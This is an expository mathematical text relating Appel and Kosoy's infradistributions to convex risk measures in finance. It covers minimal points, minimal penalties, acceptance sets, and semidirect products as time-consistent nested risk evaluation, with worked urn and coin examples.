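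Appel and Kosoy's theorem is a restatement of the bipolar theorem of convex analysis for a particular cone. The pairs (g, c) of a continuous function g and a number c with 0 ≤ g ≤ c form a closed convex cone. Its dual cone is the set of sa-measures, which are the pairs (m, b) for which m(g) + cb ≥ 0 for every (g, c) in the original cone. By the bipolar theorem, taking the dual again returns the original cone, whose nonzero members are the positive multiples of pairs (f, 1) with f a continuous function into [0, 1].

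Dividing by c picks one pair from each ray of the cone, and the set of these pairs is called a base. Konstantinides and Kountzakis use the properties of bases of cones for a similar purpose in finance, to derive representations for coherent and convex risk measures. Their investors treat a risky asset e, rather than the riskless bond, as the source of relative certainty.

Separating M from the upper completion also requires the upper completion to be closed, and the sum of two closed sets may not be closed. For example, adding the horizontal axis to the region on or above the curve y = 1/x for x > 0 gives the open half-plane y > 0. Appel and Kosoy rule this out with a compactness argument. In a convergent sequence of sums, the constants are bounded. Each constant is the sum of two nonnegative constants, one from each summand, so the summands' constants have the same bound. This limits the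 summands' negative masses, which limits their positive masses. On a compact space, the sa-measures within such bounds form a compact set, so both summands have convergent subsequences.

### Every point lies above a minimal one

A point M′ lies below a point M if M equals M′ plus an sa-measure. This is a partial order, because zero is the only sa-measure whose negative is also an sa-measure. A point of B is minimal if no other point of B lies below it. Appel and Kosoy prove in their second theorem that if B is closed and nonempty, every point of B is minimal or lies above a minimal point.

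Their proof uses Zorn's lemma, which states that if every chain in a partially ordered set has a lower bound, then every element is minimal or has a minimal element below it. A chain is a family in which any two members are comparable. For each M in B, let S(M) consist of M and all points of B below it. The bounds from the previous argument show that S(M) is compact. Along a chain these sets are nested, so any finitely many of them have a common point. By compactness, they all have a common point, which is a lower bound for the chain.

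Appel and Kosoy suspected that their proof could avoid Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, and a simpler argument does avoid it. The argument uses each point's value at the constant payoff function ½, which is m(1)/2 + b. If an sa-measure has positive mass p and negative mass n, then b ≥ n, so its value is at least (p + n)/2. The value is therefore positive for every sa-measure except zero. Since S(M) is compact, some point M₀ in it has the lowest value. Any other point of B below M₀ would also belong to S(M) and have a strictly lower value, which is impossible, so M₀ is minimal.

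The same theorem has long been known in vector optimisation, the study of problems with several objectives. In this field a cone defines which outcomes are better, and a set has the domination property if every point in it is minimal or lies above a minimal point. Compactness of the sets S(M) is a standard sufficient condition for this property, and a standard method of proof is to minimise a strictly positive linear functional, as in the argument with ½. Appel and Kosoy's theorem restates this result for the cone of sa-measures, and their own contribution is to check the compactness condition.

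Statistical decision theory has a similar result about decision rules. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is never higher and sometimes lower, and a class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by one inside. *What finite additivity can add to decision theory* notes that several earlier theorems on complete classes assume, for example, that the loss function is continuous or convex. The paper proves that if randomisation may be finitely additive, every problem with losses bounded below has a minimal complete class, which consists of Bayes rules.

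Minimal points are useful for two reasons. First, the worst-case value over the minimal points of B equals the worst-case value over all of B, because every point of B has a minimal point below it whose value is no higher. Second, if B is also convex, upper completion leaves the minimal points unchanged, and completing the minimal points alone gives the same set as completing B. The minimal points are unchanged because every added point lies above a point of B, so no added point is minimal and none lies below an old minimal point.

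Appel and Kosoy's third theorem states that if two closed convex sets have different minimal points, some payoff function has different worst-case values under them. If every minimal point of each set were in the upper completion of the other, the two upper completions would be equal, and so would their minimal points. So one set has a minimal point outside the other's upper completion, and some payoff function separates the point from that completion. The theorem requires convexity, because the set of the urn's two endpoint distributions and the whole interval between them have different minimal points but the same h. This example also shows that the minimal points need not be the smallest set of points that determines h.

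Appel and Kosoy wrote that these three theorems are fairly elementary and had probably been proved in greater generality in convex analysis. The comparison supports this for all three. The third is another application of the Hahn–Banach theorem once the first two are proved.

### Acceptance sets and the smallest penalty

The order becomes much simpler if payoff functions can be any bounded continuous functions, because upper completion then only raises the constant. To find the minimal point below (m, b), we keep m fixed and lower b as far as possible within H. This gives (m, h*(m)), where h* is the conjugate from the duality theorem. The minimal points therefore form the graph of h* wherever it is finite, and proving that they exist no longer requires Zorn's lemma or compactness. Each point of H lies above exactly one of them.

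If h is C-additive, every m in H is a probability distribution and h* is the minimal penalty. The name is justified by a short argument. Suppose α is any penalty that represents h, so that h(f) is the infimum of μ(f) + α(μ). Then h(f) ≤ μ(f) + α(μ) for every f and μ, and hence

α(μ) ≥ h(f) − μ(f) for every f.

Taking the supremum over f gives α(μ) ≥ h*(μ) for every representing penalty α. A smaller penalty corresponds to a larger set, because each distribution then appears with more constants. The smallest penalty, h*, therefore gives the largest set, H itself, and the minimal points form its lower boundary.

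Delbaen (2009), in *Representation of the penalty function*, uses the same sign convention as infra-Bayesianism. He writes the penalised worst case of a random variable ξ as the infimum of E_Q[ξ] + c(Q), and the graph of the smallest such c consists of the minimal points of a C-additive belief. The technical settings differ in that Delbaen's distributions have densities with respect to a fixed reference distribution, while Appel and Kosoy use a Polish space and a compactness condition.

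As the second form of its formula showed, the minimal penalty of μ is also the largest expected loss that μ assigns to an acceptable position. Föllmer and Schied (2008), in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, call the set of acceptable positions the acceptance set of ρ. This set is convex exactly when ρ is a convex risk measure, and a convex cone exactly when ρ is coherent.

Consider again the urn belief with b = 0.05 attached to p = 0.3, now for all bounded payoffs. A position (f₁, f₂), with the payoff on red first, is acceptable if

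0.45f₁ + 0.55f₂ ≥ 0 and 0.3f₁ + 0.7f₂ ≥ −0.05.

The two boundary lines meet at about (0.183, −0.15). Under the distribution (0.4, 0.6), no acceptable position has a higher expected loss than this corner. Its expected loss is 0.6·0.15 − 0.4·0.183, or 1/60, which is the constant we found from the lines above the graph. Under (½, ½), the supremum of the expected loss is infinite, because the position (−11t, 9t) is acceptable for every t ≥ 0 and has expected loss t. If we remove the constant 0.05, both boundary lines pass through the origin and the acceptance set becomes a cone, as coherence requires.

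A risk measure can also be defined from an acceptance set. Föllmer and Schied defined the two main examples in their original paper this way. One accepts a position if its shortfall risk stays below a given level. A related rule accepts a position if its expected utility reaches a threshold. For exponential utility with threshold −1, this rule accepts a bet on a fair coin that pays f₁ or f₂ if ½e^(−f₁) + ½e^(−f₂) ≤ 1. The entropic risk measure is the least cash that must be added to the bet to satisfy this condition.

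Acceptance sets have their own form of upper completion, since any position that is at least as good as an acceptable one in every scenario is also acceptable. The acceptance set of ρ determines ρ exactly, but a set of acceptable positions can be recovered from the risk measure it defines only if the set is suitably closed.

A single outcome is enough to show why acceptance sets don't determine infradistributions that lack cash additivity. The functionals

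h(t) = t and h(t) = min(1.5t, 0.5t + 0.5)

are both normalised, and both are nonnegative exactly when t ≥ 0. They have the same acceptance set but differ at t = ½, where their values are 0.5 and 0.75. Only cash additivity allows us to recover the size of h from its sign. For infradistributions in general, the set of all points on or below the graph of h has to replace the acceptance set.

### What the range of payoffs changes

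For functions into [0, 1], upper completion adds all sa-measures, so points can become redundant that are minimal for bounded functions. Take the set generated by (δ₁, 0) and (δ₂, 1) on two outcomes. On all bounded functions it gives

h(f) = min(f₁, f₂ + 1).

Both terms affect the value, which is 1 at f = (2, 0) even though f₁ = 2. Every point on the segment between the two generators is minimal, and the minimal penalty of a distribution is the probability that it gives outcome 2.

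If payoffs lie in [0, 1], then f₂ + 1 ≥ 1 ≥ f₁, so h(f) = f₁. The difference between the generators, (δ₂ − δ₁, 1), has a negative mass of 1 and a constant of 1, so it is an sa-measure. Therefore (δ₂, 1) and every other point of the segment lie above (δ₁, 0). The only minimal point left is (δ₁, 0), the ordinary belief that outcome 1 is certain.

The same comparison works for any two probability distributions μ and ν. The negative mass of μ − ν is their total variation distance d(μ, ν), the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. So (μ, b) lies above (ν, b′) exactly when

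b ≥ b′ + d(μ, ν).

Changing the distribution from ν to μ can lower the expected value of a payoff in [0, 1] by at most d(μ, ν). If the change raises the constant by at least that much, Murphy has no reason to make it.

This gives a formula for the constants in the compact-space theorem. Suppose h is C-additive and α is its minimal penalty on all bounded functions. The pairs (ν, b′) with b′ ≥ α(ν) represent h, so their upper completion is H. Hence the smallest constant that H contains for μ is

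min over ν of α(ν) + d(μ, ν).

The formula explains the two gaps found earlier between infra-Bayesian constants and financial penalties. For the credal urn, (½, ½) is 0.05 away from (0.45, 0.55), whose penalty is 0, so the constant for (½, ½) is 0.05. For the entropic risk measure and μ = (0.9, 0.1), the best ν is about (0.731, 0.269). Its penalty is 0.111 and its distance from μ is 0.169, so the constant for μ is 0.280.

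In the entropic example, every distribution on the two outcomes gives a minimal point on all bounded functions. For payoffs in [0, 1], only those that give the first outcome a probability p between 0.269 and 0.731 stay minimal. As p increases, the penalty changes at the rate ln(p/(1 − p)), which exceeds 1 once p is above 0.731. Beyond that value, the penalty grows faster than the distance between distributions, so the further distributions are redundant. By symmetry, so are those with p below 0.269.

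The difference between the two domains is ultimately a question of extension. The values of h on functions into [0, 1] do not determine its values elsewhere. Both f₁ and min(f₁, f₂ + 1), for example, extend the same functional. If k is any monotone, cash-additive extension of h, then for every g into [0, 1],

k(f) ≥ h(g) + inf(f − g),

because f is at least g plus the constant inf(f − g). The supremum of the right-hand side over g is therefore the smallest such extension. For h(f) = f₁, the best choice is g = (1, 0), and the result is min(f₁, f₂ + 1). So the functional in the example is the smallest cash-additive extension of "outcome 1 is certain". Its minimal penalty is the smallest constant that H contains for each distribution. The same holds for every C-additive belief on [0, 1].

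The minimal points generate the largest extension if their total masses are bounded. Any closed convex set of a-measures that represents h on [0, 1] has H as its upper completion. It therefore contains all the minimal points of H, so its worst-case values can't exceed those computed from the minimal points alone. In the example, the only minimal point gives f₁. Appel treats this largest extension as the canonical extension from functions with values in [0, 1] to all bounded functions.

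In *Niveloids and Their Extensions: Risk Measures on Small Domains* (2014), Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini studied the general problem of when a functional on a smaller set extends to a niveloid (a monotone, cash-additive functional) on the whole space. Functions into [0, 1] are a small domain in this sense, so the extension formula for C-additive beliefs is unlikely to be new. In imprecise probability, Pelessoni and Vicig developed a similar tool, the convex natural extension, which can also correct inconsistent prices if those prices avoid unbounded sure loss.

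Nonnegative payoffs of any size are an intermediate case, in which upper completion adds exactly the a-measures. In the example, (δ₂, 1) stays minimal under this rule because δ₂ − δ₁ has a negative part. Appel considered this version but objected that if payoffs have no upper limit, the normalisation h(1) = 1 is no better motivated than h(10) = 10. He recalled that he and Kosoy changed their minds about three times over which upper completion to use. For their later work they chose all bounded continuous functions, mainly because operations such as combining beliefs behave better with these functions.

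### Classes of infradistributions

If h is defined on all bounded continuous functions, many of its properties can be determined from its minimal points (λμ, b). Most of these properties have established names in finance.

| Class | Minimal points | Condition on h | Financial counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| homogeneous | b = 0 | h(af) = a·h(f) for a ≥ 0 | positive homogeneity |
| 1-Lipschitz | λ ≤ 1 | h changes by at most the largest change in f | cash subadditivity |
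| C-additive | λ = 1 | h(f + c) = h(f) + c | cash additivity |
| crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(af + c) = a·h(f) + c for a ≥ 0 | coherence |
| sharp | all probability distributions on a compact set C, with b = 0 | h(f) = min of f over C | worst case over the scenarios in C |
| cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 | positive homogeneity after a shift |

Ruszczyński and Shapiro's 2006 paper contains a similar list for convex risk functions. Monotonicity holds exactly when the representing measures are nonnegative, cash additivity when their total mass is 1, and positive homogeneity when the penalty is zero on all of them. The homogeneous, C-additive and crisp rows of the table restate these results with the sign reversed.

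Appel and Kosoy prove the homogeneous case by separating two convex sets, but the conjugate gives a shorter proof. Let h be homogeneous. If h(f) − m(f) is positive for some f, then replacing f by af multiplies this difference by a, so letting a grow makes the supremum infinite. Otherwise the supremum is 0, attained at f = 0. So the only finite constant is b = 0. The same argument shows that the minimal penalty of a coherent risk measure is either 0 or infinite.

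A homogeneous belief need not be crisp, as the functional

h(f) = min((f₁ + f₂)/2, 2f₁)

shows. Its minimal points all have b = 0, but one of them has a total mass of 2. Appel offers a reading of masses below 1, as a probability of never getting to draw from the distribution at all, but has none for masses above 1. The same functional shows a further effect of the domain. On all bounded functions, h(c) = c for every constant c is enough for C-additivity, because it rules out every total mass other than 1. On [0, 1] this is not enough. Here h(c) = c for every c from 0 to 1, but h(0, 0.5) = 0 and h(0.5, 1) = 0.75, so a sure payment of 0.5 raises the value by 0.75. Negative constants expose the difference, since h(−1, −1) = −2.

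In the 1-Lipschitz row, the bound λ ≤ 1 follows from the general fact that no total mass in H exceeds the Lipschitz constant. Nicole El Karoui and Claudia Ravanelli introduced the corresponding financial property in 2009 as cash subadditivity. In terms of h, it requires h(f + c) ≤ h(f) + c for every c ≥ 0, so that a sure future payment is worth at most its face value today. For monotone functionals this is the same as being 1-Lipschitz. If t is the largest difference between f and g, then f ≤ g + t, and hence

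h(f) ≤ h(g + t) ≤ h(g) + t.

Conversely, adding c to a payoff changes it by exactly c everywhere, so a 1-Lipschitz functional can rise by at most c.

The financial motivation is uncertainty about interest rates. Föllmer and Schied work with discounted quantities, so one unit of cash is worth one unit at any date. If the discounting is uncertain, a future unit may be worth only 0.9 today, and λ acts as a discount factor. Appel and Kosoy's characterisation restates the earlier one, although they arrived at masses below 1 in a different way.

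C-additivity also ensures that joint beliefs built from several stages have the right marginals. Föllmer and Weber separate two kinds of caution in maxmin and variational preferences. A concave utility function expresses ordinary risk aversion, and a convex risk measure expresses aversion to the risk of using a wrong model. The classes in the table concern only the second kind, because f already contains utilities.

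Some implications between the classes follow immediately from the minimal points. Any two of the equations b = 0, λ = 1 and λ + b = 1 imply the third, so any two of homogeneity, C-additivity and cohomogeneity make a belief crisp. Homogeneity and the 1-Lipschitz property together also make a belief crisp, because the normalisation h(1) = 1 requires λ + b ≥ 1 at every point, which with b = 0 and λ ≤ 1 gives λ = 1.

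A sharp belief describes an agent who knows only that the outcome lies in a set C. Walley calls the corresponding lower prevision vacuous relative to C. Appel and Kosoy compare sharp beliefs to point masses in ordinary probability and prove that a sharp belief is never a mixture of other crisp beliefs. With two outcomes, a crisp belief is an interval of probabilities [a, b]. The only intervals that are not mixtures of others are [0, 0], [1, 1] and [0, 1], which are all sharp.

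Appel and Kosoy expected other crisp beliefs to share this property, and there are examples with only three outcomes. One is the segment of distributions from certainty of outcome 1 to an even chance of outcomes 2 and 3. If this segment were a mixture of two credal sets, each would have to be a point or a parallel segment. Each would also have to start at certainty of outcome 1, because that distribution is not a mixture of others, and end where outcome 1 has probability 0. Both sets would then equal the original segment, so it can't be split, even though it isn't sharp.

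### Cohomogeneous beliefs as a shifted known class

Cohomogeneity is the only row without an established financial name. The reduction below is original here and comes from none of the works named so far. Let h be an infradistribution on all bounded continuous functions, and define

k(f) = h(1 + f) − 1.

For a ≥ 0, the condition in the table gives

k(af) = h(1 + af) − 1 = −a + a·h(1 + f) = a·k(f).

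The steps also work in reverse, so h is cohomogeneous exactly when k is positively homogeneous. The shift replaces each value λμ(f) + b from the set H by λμ(f) + (λ + b − 1), where the new constant is 0 exactly when λ + b = 1.

The functional k is still concave and monotone, and k(0) = 0. Since b ≥ 0, the total masses are at most 1, so k is 1-Lipschitz. Thus −k has every property of a coherent risk measure except that cash subadditivity replaces cash additivity. The normalisation h(0) = 0 becomes k(−1) = −1, while k(1) may be less than 1.

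The urn belief that violated cash additivity in the introduction is an example. Its endpoints are the a-measure with masses (0.45, 0.55) and b = 0 and the one with masses (0.27, 0.63) and b = 0.1. Both satisfy λ + b = 1, and

k(f) = min(0.45f₁ + 0.55f₂, 0.27f₁ + 0.63f₂).

No constants remain, so doubling f doubles k(f). The value k(1, 1) is 0.9, which shows the failure of cash additivity.

The shift has a concrete meaning if 1 is the best possible payoff. Let ℓ = 1 − f be the shortfall from this best case. Then

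h(f) = 1 − max of m(ℓ) over the measures m of the minimal points.

A cohomogeneous agent minimises a worst-case expected shortfall, which scales with ℓ. Cohomogeneous beliefs scale from the best payoff, 1, rather than from the worst payoff, 0, as homogeneous beliefs do.

Appel interprets the constant b as the probability that the experiment never starts and the agent receives the maximum payoff of 1. If this event is added to X as an extra outcome, each minimal point becomes a probability distribution on the larger space, with mass b on the extra outcome. In the urn example, the two endpoints become (0.45, 0.55, 0) and (0.27, 0.63, 0.1). The belief is then an ordinary credal set on three outcomes, applied to payoff functions that equal 1 on the third.

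Cohomogeneous beliefs are therefore a variant of a known class. They matter in infra-Bayesianism because updating preserves cohomogeneity if the agent assigns the value 1 to everything the observation ruled out.

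## Beliefs built in stages: semidirect products and nested risk mappings

The beliefs considered so far concern a single outcome. An agent that acts over time also needs beliefs about sequences of outcomes, in which the second may depend on the first. Infra-Bayesianism builds these joint beliefs with an operation called the semidirect product. In finance, the same operation gives today's risk of a position that the holder will reassess later.

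### Backward evaluation

Let h be an infradistribution over a first outcome x in a space X. For each x, let K(x) be an infradistribution over a second outcome y in a space Y. The semidirect product of h and K is

(h⋉K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y))).

The inner part holds x fixed and takes the worst case over y, which gives one number for each x. Then h takes the worst case of these numbers over x. The calculation runs from the last stage to the first.

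Suppose an agent will toss two coins, each with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and a bet pays 1 if the coins match. If the first coin lands heads, the agent wins when the second lands heads, which is worth 0.4 in the worst case. If the first coin lands tails, the agent wins when the second lands tails, which is also worth 0.4 in the worst case. The value is 0.4 however the first coin lands, so the semidirect product gives the bet the value 0.4.

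The function x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·)) must be bounded and continuous, because h can't evaluate it otherwise. Appel and Kosoy ensure this with three conditions on K, and they call a map that meets them an infrakernel:

- one Lipschitz constant works for all the K(x),
- K(x)(f) changes continuously with x for every f,
- for x in a compact set, the K(x) share a compact ε-almost-support for every ε > 0.

Under these conditions h⋉K is again an infradistribution, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of those of h and K. If h and every K(x) are homogeneous, then so is h⋉K, and the same holds for cohomogeneous, C-additive, crisp and sharp. In the sharp case, h is the worst case over a set C and K(x) is the worst case over a set C(x), so h⋉K is the worst case over all pairs (x, y) with x in C and y in C(x).

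A prior over hypotheses is a special case. Let x be the hypothesis, let K(x) be the belief under that hypothesis, and consider payoffs that depend only on y. If h is an ordinary probability distribution, the value of a payoff is the average, under h, of its worst-case values under the hypotheses. If h is a credal set, the agent is also unsure about the prior. Suppose a bet has a worst-case value of 0.3 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under another, and the prior probability of the less favourable hypothesis lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The bet is then worth 0.6·0.3 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.38.

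### Dependence between the coins

If the two coins are independent and have chances of heads p and q, they match with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

For p and q between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest value is 0.48, which occurs when one is 0.4 and the other is 0.6. The staged value is lower because Murphy can choose the second coin's bias after seeing the first result, setting q = 0.4 after heads and q = 0.6 after tails. No single q does both, so this joint distribution isn't a pair of independent coins or a mixture of such pairs.

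Under the staged belief, the interval for the second coin is still the same after heads as after tails, so the agent learns nothing about the second coin from the first result. This property is called epistemic irrelevance in imprecise probability, and it is weaker than requiring the coins to be independent under every distribution in the set.

Epistemic irrelevance also has a direction, so the order of the stages can matter. The matching bet is symmetric in the two coins and is worth 0.4 in either order. A different bet pays ½ if the first coin shows tails, and if the first coin shows heads, it pays 1 when the second shows heads and 0 when the second shows tails. With the first coin in the first stage, this bet is worth 0.4 after heads and 0.5 after tails, so its total value is 0.6·0.4 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.44.

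With the stages reversed, the second coin's result comes first. If it is heads, the first coin decides between payoffs of 1 and ½, and the worst case is 0.4·1 + 0.6·½ = 0.7. If it is tails, the payoffs are 0 and ½, and the worst case is 0.4·½ = 0.2. The overall worst case is therefore 0.4·0.7 + 0.6·0.2 = 0.40. Under the joint distribution that produces it, the second coin's chance of heads, given that the first shows heads, is only 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31, which the original order rules out.

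When K(x) is the same belief k for every x, Appel and Kosoy call h⋉K the direct product of h and k. The direct product is associative, so three or more stages need no brackets, but it is not commutative. For ordinary probability distributions it is commutative, because Fubini's theorem lets us integrate in either order.

### Rectangular sets and time consistency

An agent who believes only in independent pairs values the matching bet at 0.48 and would give up a sure payment of 0.45 for it. After the first toss, q can still be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so the bet is worth only 0.4 whichever way the coin landed, and the agent would rather have the 0.45 back. An agent who holds the staged belief values the bet at 0.4 both before and after the toss.

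This reversal cannot happen if the set of joint distributions is rectangular, a condition that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003). For two stages, a set is rectangular if it contains every joint distribution formed by taking the first-stage distribution from one member and, for each x, the second-stage distribution after x from any member.

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and every distribution in a credal set P gives every x positive probability. Let R be the set of all such combinations of members of P. R is closed and convex, and staged evaluation gives the worst case over R, because the first-stage minimum and each second-stage minimum are taken separately. P is a subset of R, so staged evaluation never gives a higher value than the worst case over P. The two values are equal for every payoff if and only if P = R, since different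 closed convex sets have different worst cases for some payoff. In the coin example, R is the set of joint distributions in the semidirect product.

The financial literature calls the corresponding property time consistency. *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Processes, Cadlag Modification* describes it as the freedom to compute the risk of a later position directly or in two steps, with the same result. If ρ₀ is the risk measure at the start for positions that pay at the end, ρ₀₁ the one for positions that pay at the intermediate date, and ρ₁ the conditional risk at that date, the condition is

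ρ₀(f) = ρ₀₁(−ρ₁(f)).

Setting h = −ρ in all three places removes the minus signs and gives the semidirect product, h₀(f) = h₀₁(h₁(f)). *Time-consistent investment under model uncertainty* (2013) notes that, for coherent risk measures, time consistency implies a pasting property for the representing measures. This property is the financial form of rectangularity.

Average Value at Risk shows that time consistency is a real restriction. Applying it in stages can give a different value from applying it once, and neither method is always more cautious. At level 0.8, it allows a fair coin's probability of heads to range from 0.375 to 0.625. Applied in stages to two fair coins, it therefore values a bet that pays 1 on two heads at 0.375², or about 0.141. Applied once to the pair, it allows each of the four results a probability of at most 0.25·1.25 = 0.3125, so the same bet is worth 1 − 3·0.3125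 = 0.0625. A bet that pays 1 unless both coins show tails is worth 1 − 0.625², or about 0.609, in stages and 1 − 0.3125 = 0.6875 in a single evaluation.

Some joint beliefs therefore cannot be built in stages. In ordinary probability theory, the disintegration theorem splits any joint distribution on a pair of Polish spaces into a marginal and conditional distributions, but Appel and Kosoy found that infradistributions have no such theorem in general. Appel later showed that every crisp belief has a canonical nearby belief that does split this way. In the finite setting above, the worst case over R is a natural candidate for that nearby belief.

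### Earlier forms of the same operation

Nested evaluation has a long history in finance. Kai Detlefsen and Giacomo Scandolo studied conditional convex risk measures in 2005, and Ruszczyński and Shapiro's *Conditional Risk Mappings* (2006) treats similar maps and their compositions. Patrick Cheridito, Freddy Delbaen and Michael Kupper developed dynamic risk measures in discrete time in 2006. In a 2011 paper, Cheridito and Kupper used the fact that every time-consistent dynamic risk measure is a composition of one-step risk measures. In Ruszczyński's 2010 work on Markov decision processes, a risk transition mapping evaluates the next state given the current one, as an infrakernel does.

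A conditional risk measure is cash additive even for amounts that depend on x, provided the holder knows x at the intermediate date. An infrakernel needs no separate axiom for this. Each K(x) treats x as fixed, so u(x) is a constant to it, and C-additivity of every K(x) gives

K(x)(f(x, ·) + u(x)) = K(x)(f(x, ·)) + u(x).

On finite spaces, C-additive infrakernels are thus conditional convex risk measures with the sign reversed, if every x has positive reference probability.

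On infinite spaces, the usual financial framework fixes a reference distribution and ignores events that have probability zero under it. Infra-Bayesianism has no reference distribution, so it must define K(x) at every x, which is why it requires continuity in x. Without a reference distribution, it can also include beliefs that the usual financial framework excludes. For example, total ignorance about a number in [0, 1] includes, for each number, the distribution that puts all its probability there, and no reference distribution can give positive probability to every number.

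For crisp beliefs, the closest theorem is Walley's marginal extension theorem of 1991. Given a lower prevision P for payoffs that depend on x and a conditional lower prevision P(· | x) for each x, P(P(f | x)) is the smallest coherent joint lower prevision compatible with both. For finitely many outcomes, this follows because the semidirect product contains every joint distribution whose marginal lies in the credal set of P and whose conditional given each x lies in the credal set of P(· | x). Any other joint belief that satisfies these constraints is a subset of the semidirect product, so its worst-case values are at least as high. The 0.48 for independent coins is one such higher value.

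The crisp semidirect product restates marginal extension, except for the continuity conditions on infinite spaces. The C-additive semidirect product restates the composition of conditional risk measures in the finite case and is a variant of it on Polish spaces. For general infradistributions, the semidirect product is a variant of that composition without cash additivity.

### A choice for every first outcome

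The set form of the semidirect product shows how masses and constants pass from one stage to the next. Let (m, b) be an a-measure from the set of h. For each x, let s(x) = (mₓ, bₓ) be an a-measure from the set of K(x). The map s records Murphy's plan for the second stage, and we need it to be measurable and bounded so that integrals over x make sense. Together they give the joint a-measure (M, B), where

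M(f) = ∫ mₓ(f(x, ·)) dm(x) and B = b + ∫ bₓ dm(x).

Appel and Kosoy prove that the worst case over all these pairs is h⋉K. One direction follows from the definitions. At each x, the value mₓ(f(x, ·)) + bₓ is at least K(x)(f(x, ·)), so integrating over m and adding b gives

M(f) + B ≥ ∫ K(x)(f(x, ·)) dm(x) + b ≥ (h⋉K)(f).

For the other direction, we choose (m, b) within ε of the worst case for the function x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·)), and each s(x) within ε of the worst case for f(x, ·). Then M(f) + B exceeds (h⋉K)(f) by at most ε plus ε times the mass of m. On a finite X this completes the proof. On an infinite X, s must also be measurable, and a measurable selection theorem lets us choose it that way. The set of resulting pairs may not be closed, convex and upper-complete, but taking its closed, convex, upper completion doesn't change any worst case.

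The formula for B is easier to read if we again treat a constant as mass on one extra outcome, as Appel and Kosoy do. The joint measure is then an ordinary product of a measure and a kernel, except that we merge all the extra outcomes at the end.

Each second-stage constant is multiplied by the mass that reaches it. In the urn belief that lacked cash additivity, one a-measure had b = 0.1 and masses 0.27 and 0.63, which sum to 0.9. If a second stage adds a constant of 0.05 after either colour, the total constant is 0.1 + 0.9·0.05 = 0.145. If we again read masses below 1 as discount factors, the term 0.9·0.05 is the present value of a later payment of 0.05.

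### Penalties add across stages

If h and every K(x) are C-additive, all the measures are probability distributions and the constants are penalties. Write Q_X for the first-stage marginal of a joint distribution Q and Qₓ for its conditional distribution given x. Let α₀ be the minimal penalty of h and αₓ that of K(x). The formula for B becomes

α(Q) = α₀(Q_X) + E[αₓ(Qₓ)],

where the expectation is over x drawn from Q_X.

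The set form shows that the minimal penalty of Q is at most this sum. For a finite X, we can show that it is also no smaller by constructing a suitable payoff. Let u be any function of x, and for each x let gₓ be a function of y. Define

f(x, y) = u(x) + gₓ(y) − K(x)(gₓ).

C-additivity gives K(x)(f(x, ·)) = u(x), so (h⋉K)(f) = h(u). Taking the expectation of f under Q then gives

(h⋉K)(f) − Q(f) = [h(u) − Q_X(u)] + E[K(x)(gₓ) − Qₓ(gₓ)].

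The left side can't exceed the minimal penalty of Q for any choice of u and gₓ. We can choose u and gₓ to bring the first bracket as close as we like to α₀(Q_X) and the second to αₓ(Qₓ) at every x. If the penalties are infinite, we can choose u and gₓ to make the right side as large as we like.

For credal sets, every penalty is 0 or infinite, so the sum is 0 exactly when Q_X lies in the first-stage set and each Qₓ with positive weight lies in the corresponding second-stage set. Rectangularity is therefore a special case of the addition rule.

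In finance this rule is called the cocycle condition. According to *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Processes, Cadlag Modification*, Jocelyne Bion-Nadal first proved that it is equivalent to time consistency for risk measures that are continuous from below. Hans Föllmer and Irina Penner then proved the equivalence in discrete time for normalised risk measures that are continuous from above, under an additional assumption about finite penalties. *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Processes* extends the result to dynamic risk measures continuous from above in general. The counterpart of the conditional penalty αₓ is the smallest penalty that represents a conditional convex risk measure, as defined in *Dynamic risk measures* (2010). The addition rule for C-additive infradistributions is a restatement of the cocycle condition in the finite case. With masses other than 1, the formula for B is a variant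 of that condition.

Entropic penalties provide a check. For a reference distribution P on pairs, let

h(f) = −ln E_P[e^(−f)].

Evaluating f in stages first gives −ln E[e^(−f) | x]. Exponentiating the negative of this in the outer stage removes the logarithm, and averaging over x gives h(f) again. So the entropic risk measure is time consistent. Its penalty is relative entropy, for which the addition rule is the standard chain rule:

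H(Q | P) = H(Q_X | P_X) + E[H(Qₓ | Pₓ)].

Let P describe two independent fair coins. Let Q give the first coin a 0.9 chance of heads, and the second coin a 0.9 chance of heads if the first lands heads and a 0.5 chance if it lands tails. A coin with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) has a penalty of about 0.368 and a fair coin has a penalty of 0, so the rule gives 0.368 + 0.9·0.368 + 0.1·0 ≈ 0.699. The four joint probabilities under Q are 0.81, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.05, and summing q ln(4q) over them directly also gives about 0.699.

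Appel and Kosoy prove a related bound for ordinary entropy. On a finite space, the entropy of a crisp belief is the highest Shannon entropy of any distribution in its credal set. The entropy of a crisp semidirect product is at most the entropy of the first stage plus the worst-case expected entropy of the second. This follows from the chain rule for entropy, because the maximum of a sum can't exceed the sum of the maxima.

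The inequality can be strict. Suppose the chance of heads on the first toss is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent tosses a second, fair coin only if the first lands heads. The first toss has its highest entropy, ln 2, when the chance of heads is 0.5. The second toss adds the most entropy, 0.9 ln 2, when that chance is 0.9. The bound is the sum of these two maxima, 1.9 ln 2, or about 1.317. The highest joint entropy is ln 3, or about 1.099, which occurs when the chance of heads on the first toss is ⅔ and the three possible results are equally likely.

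### Recovering the first stage

Adding a second stage shouldn't change what the agent believes about the first. To test this, we evaluate a payoff u that depends only on x:

(h⋉K)(u) = h(x ↦ K(x)(u(x))).

Inside K(x), u(x) is a constant, so if every K(x) is C-additive, K(x) returns u(x) and the right side is h(u). This is Appel and Kosoy's proof that projecting h⋉K onto X gives back h.

Without C-additivity the projection can fail, even if the second stage has only one possible outcome and so nothing is uncertain. Let

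K(c) = min(2c, 1).

K is concave and monotone and satisfies K(0) = 0 and K(1) = 1, so it is an infradistribution. Its set contains one element with mass 2 and constant 0, and another with mass 0 and constant 1. K assigns a sure payment of ½ the value 1. If the first-stage belief h is C-additive, h assigns this payment ½, but h⋉K assigns it 1.

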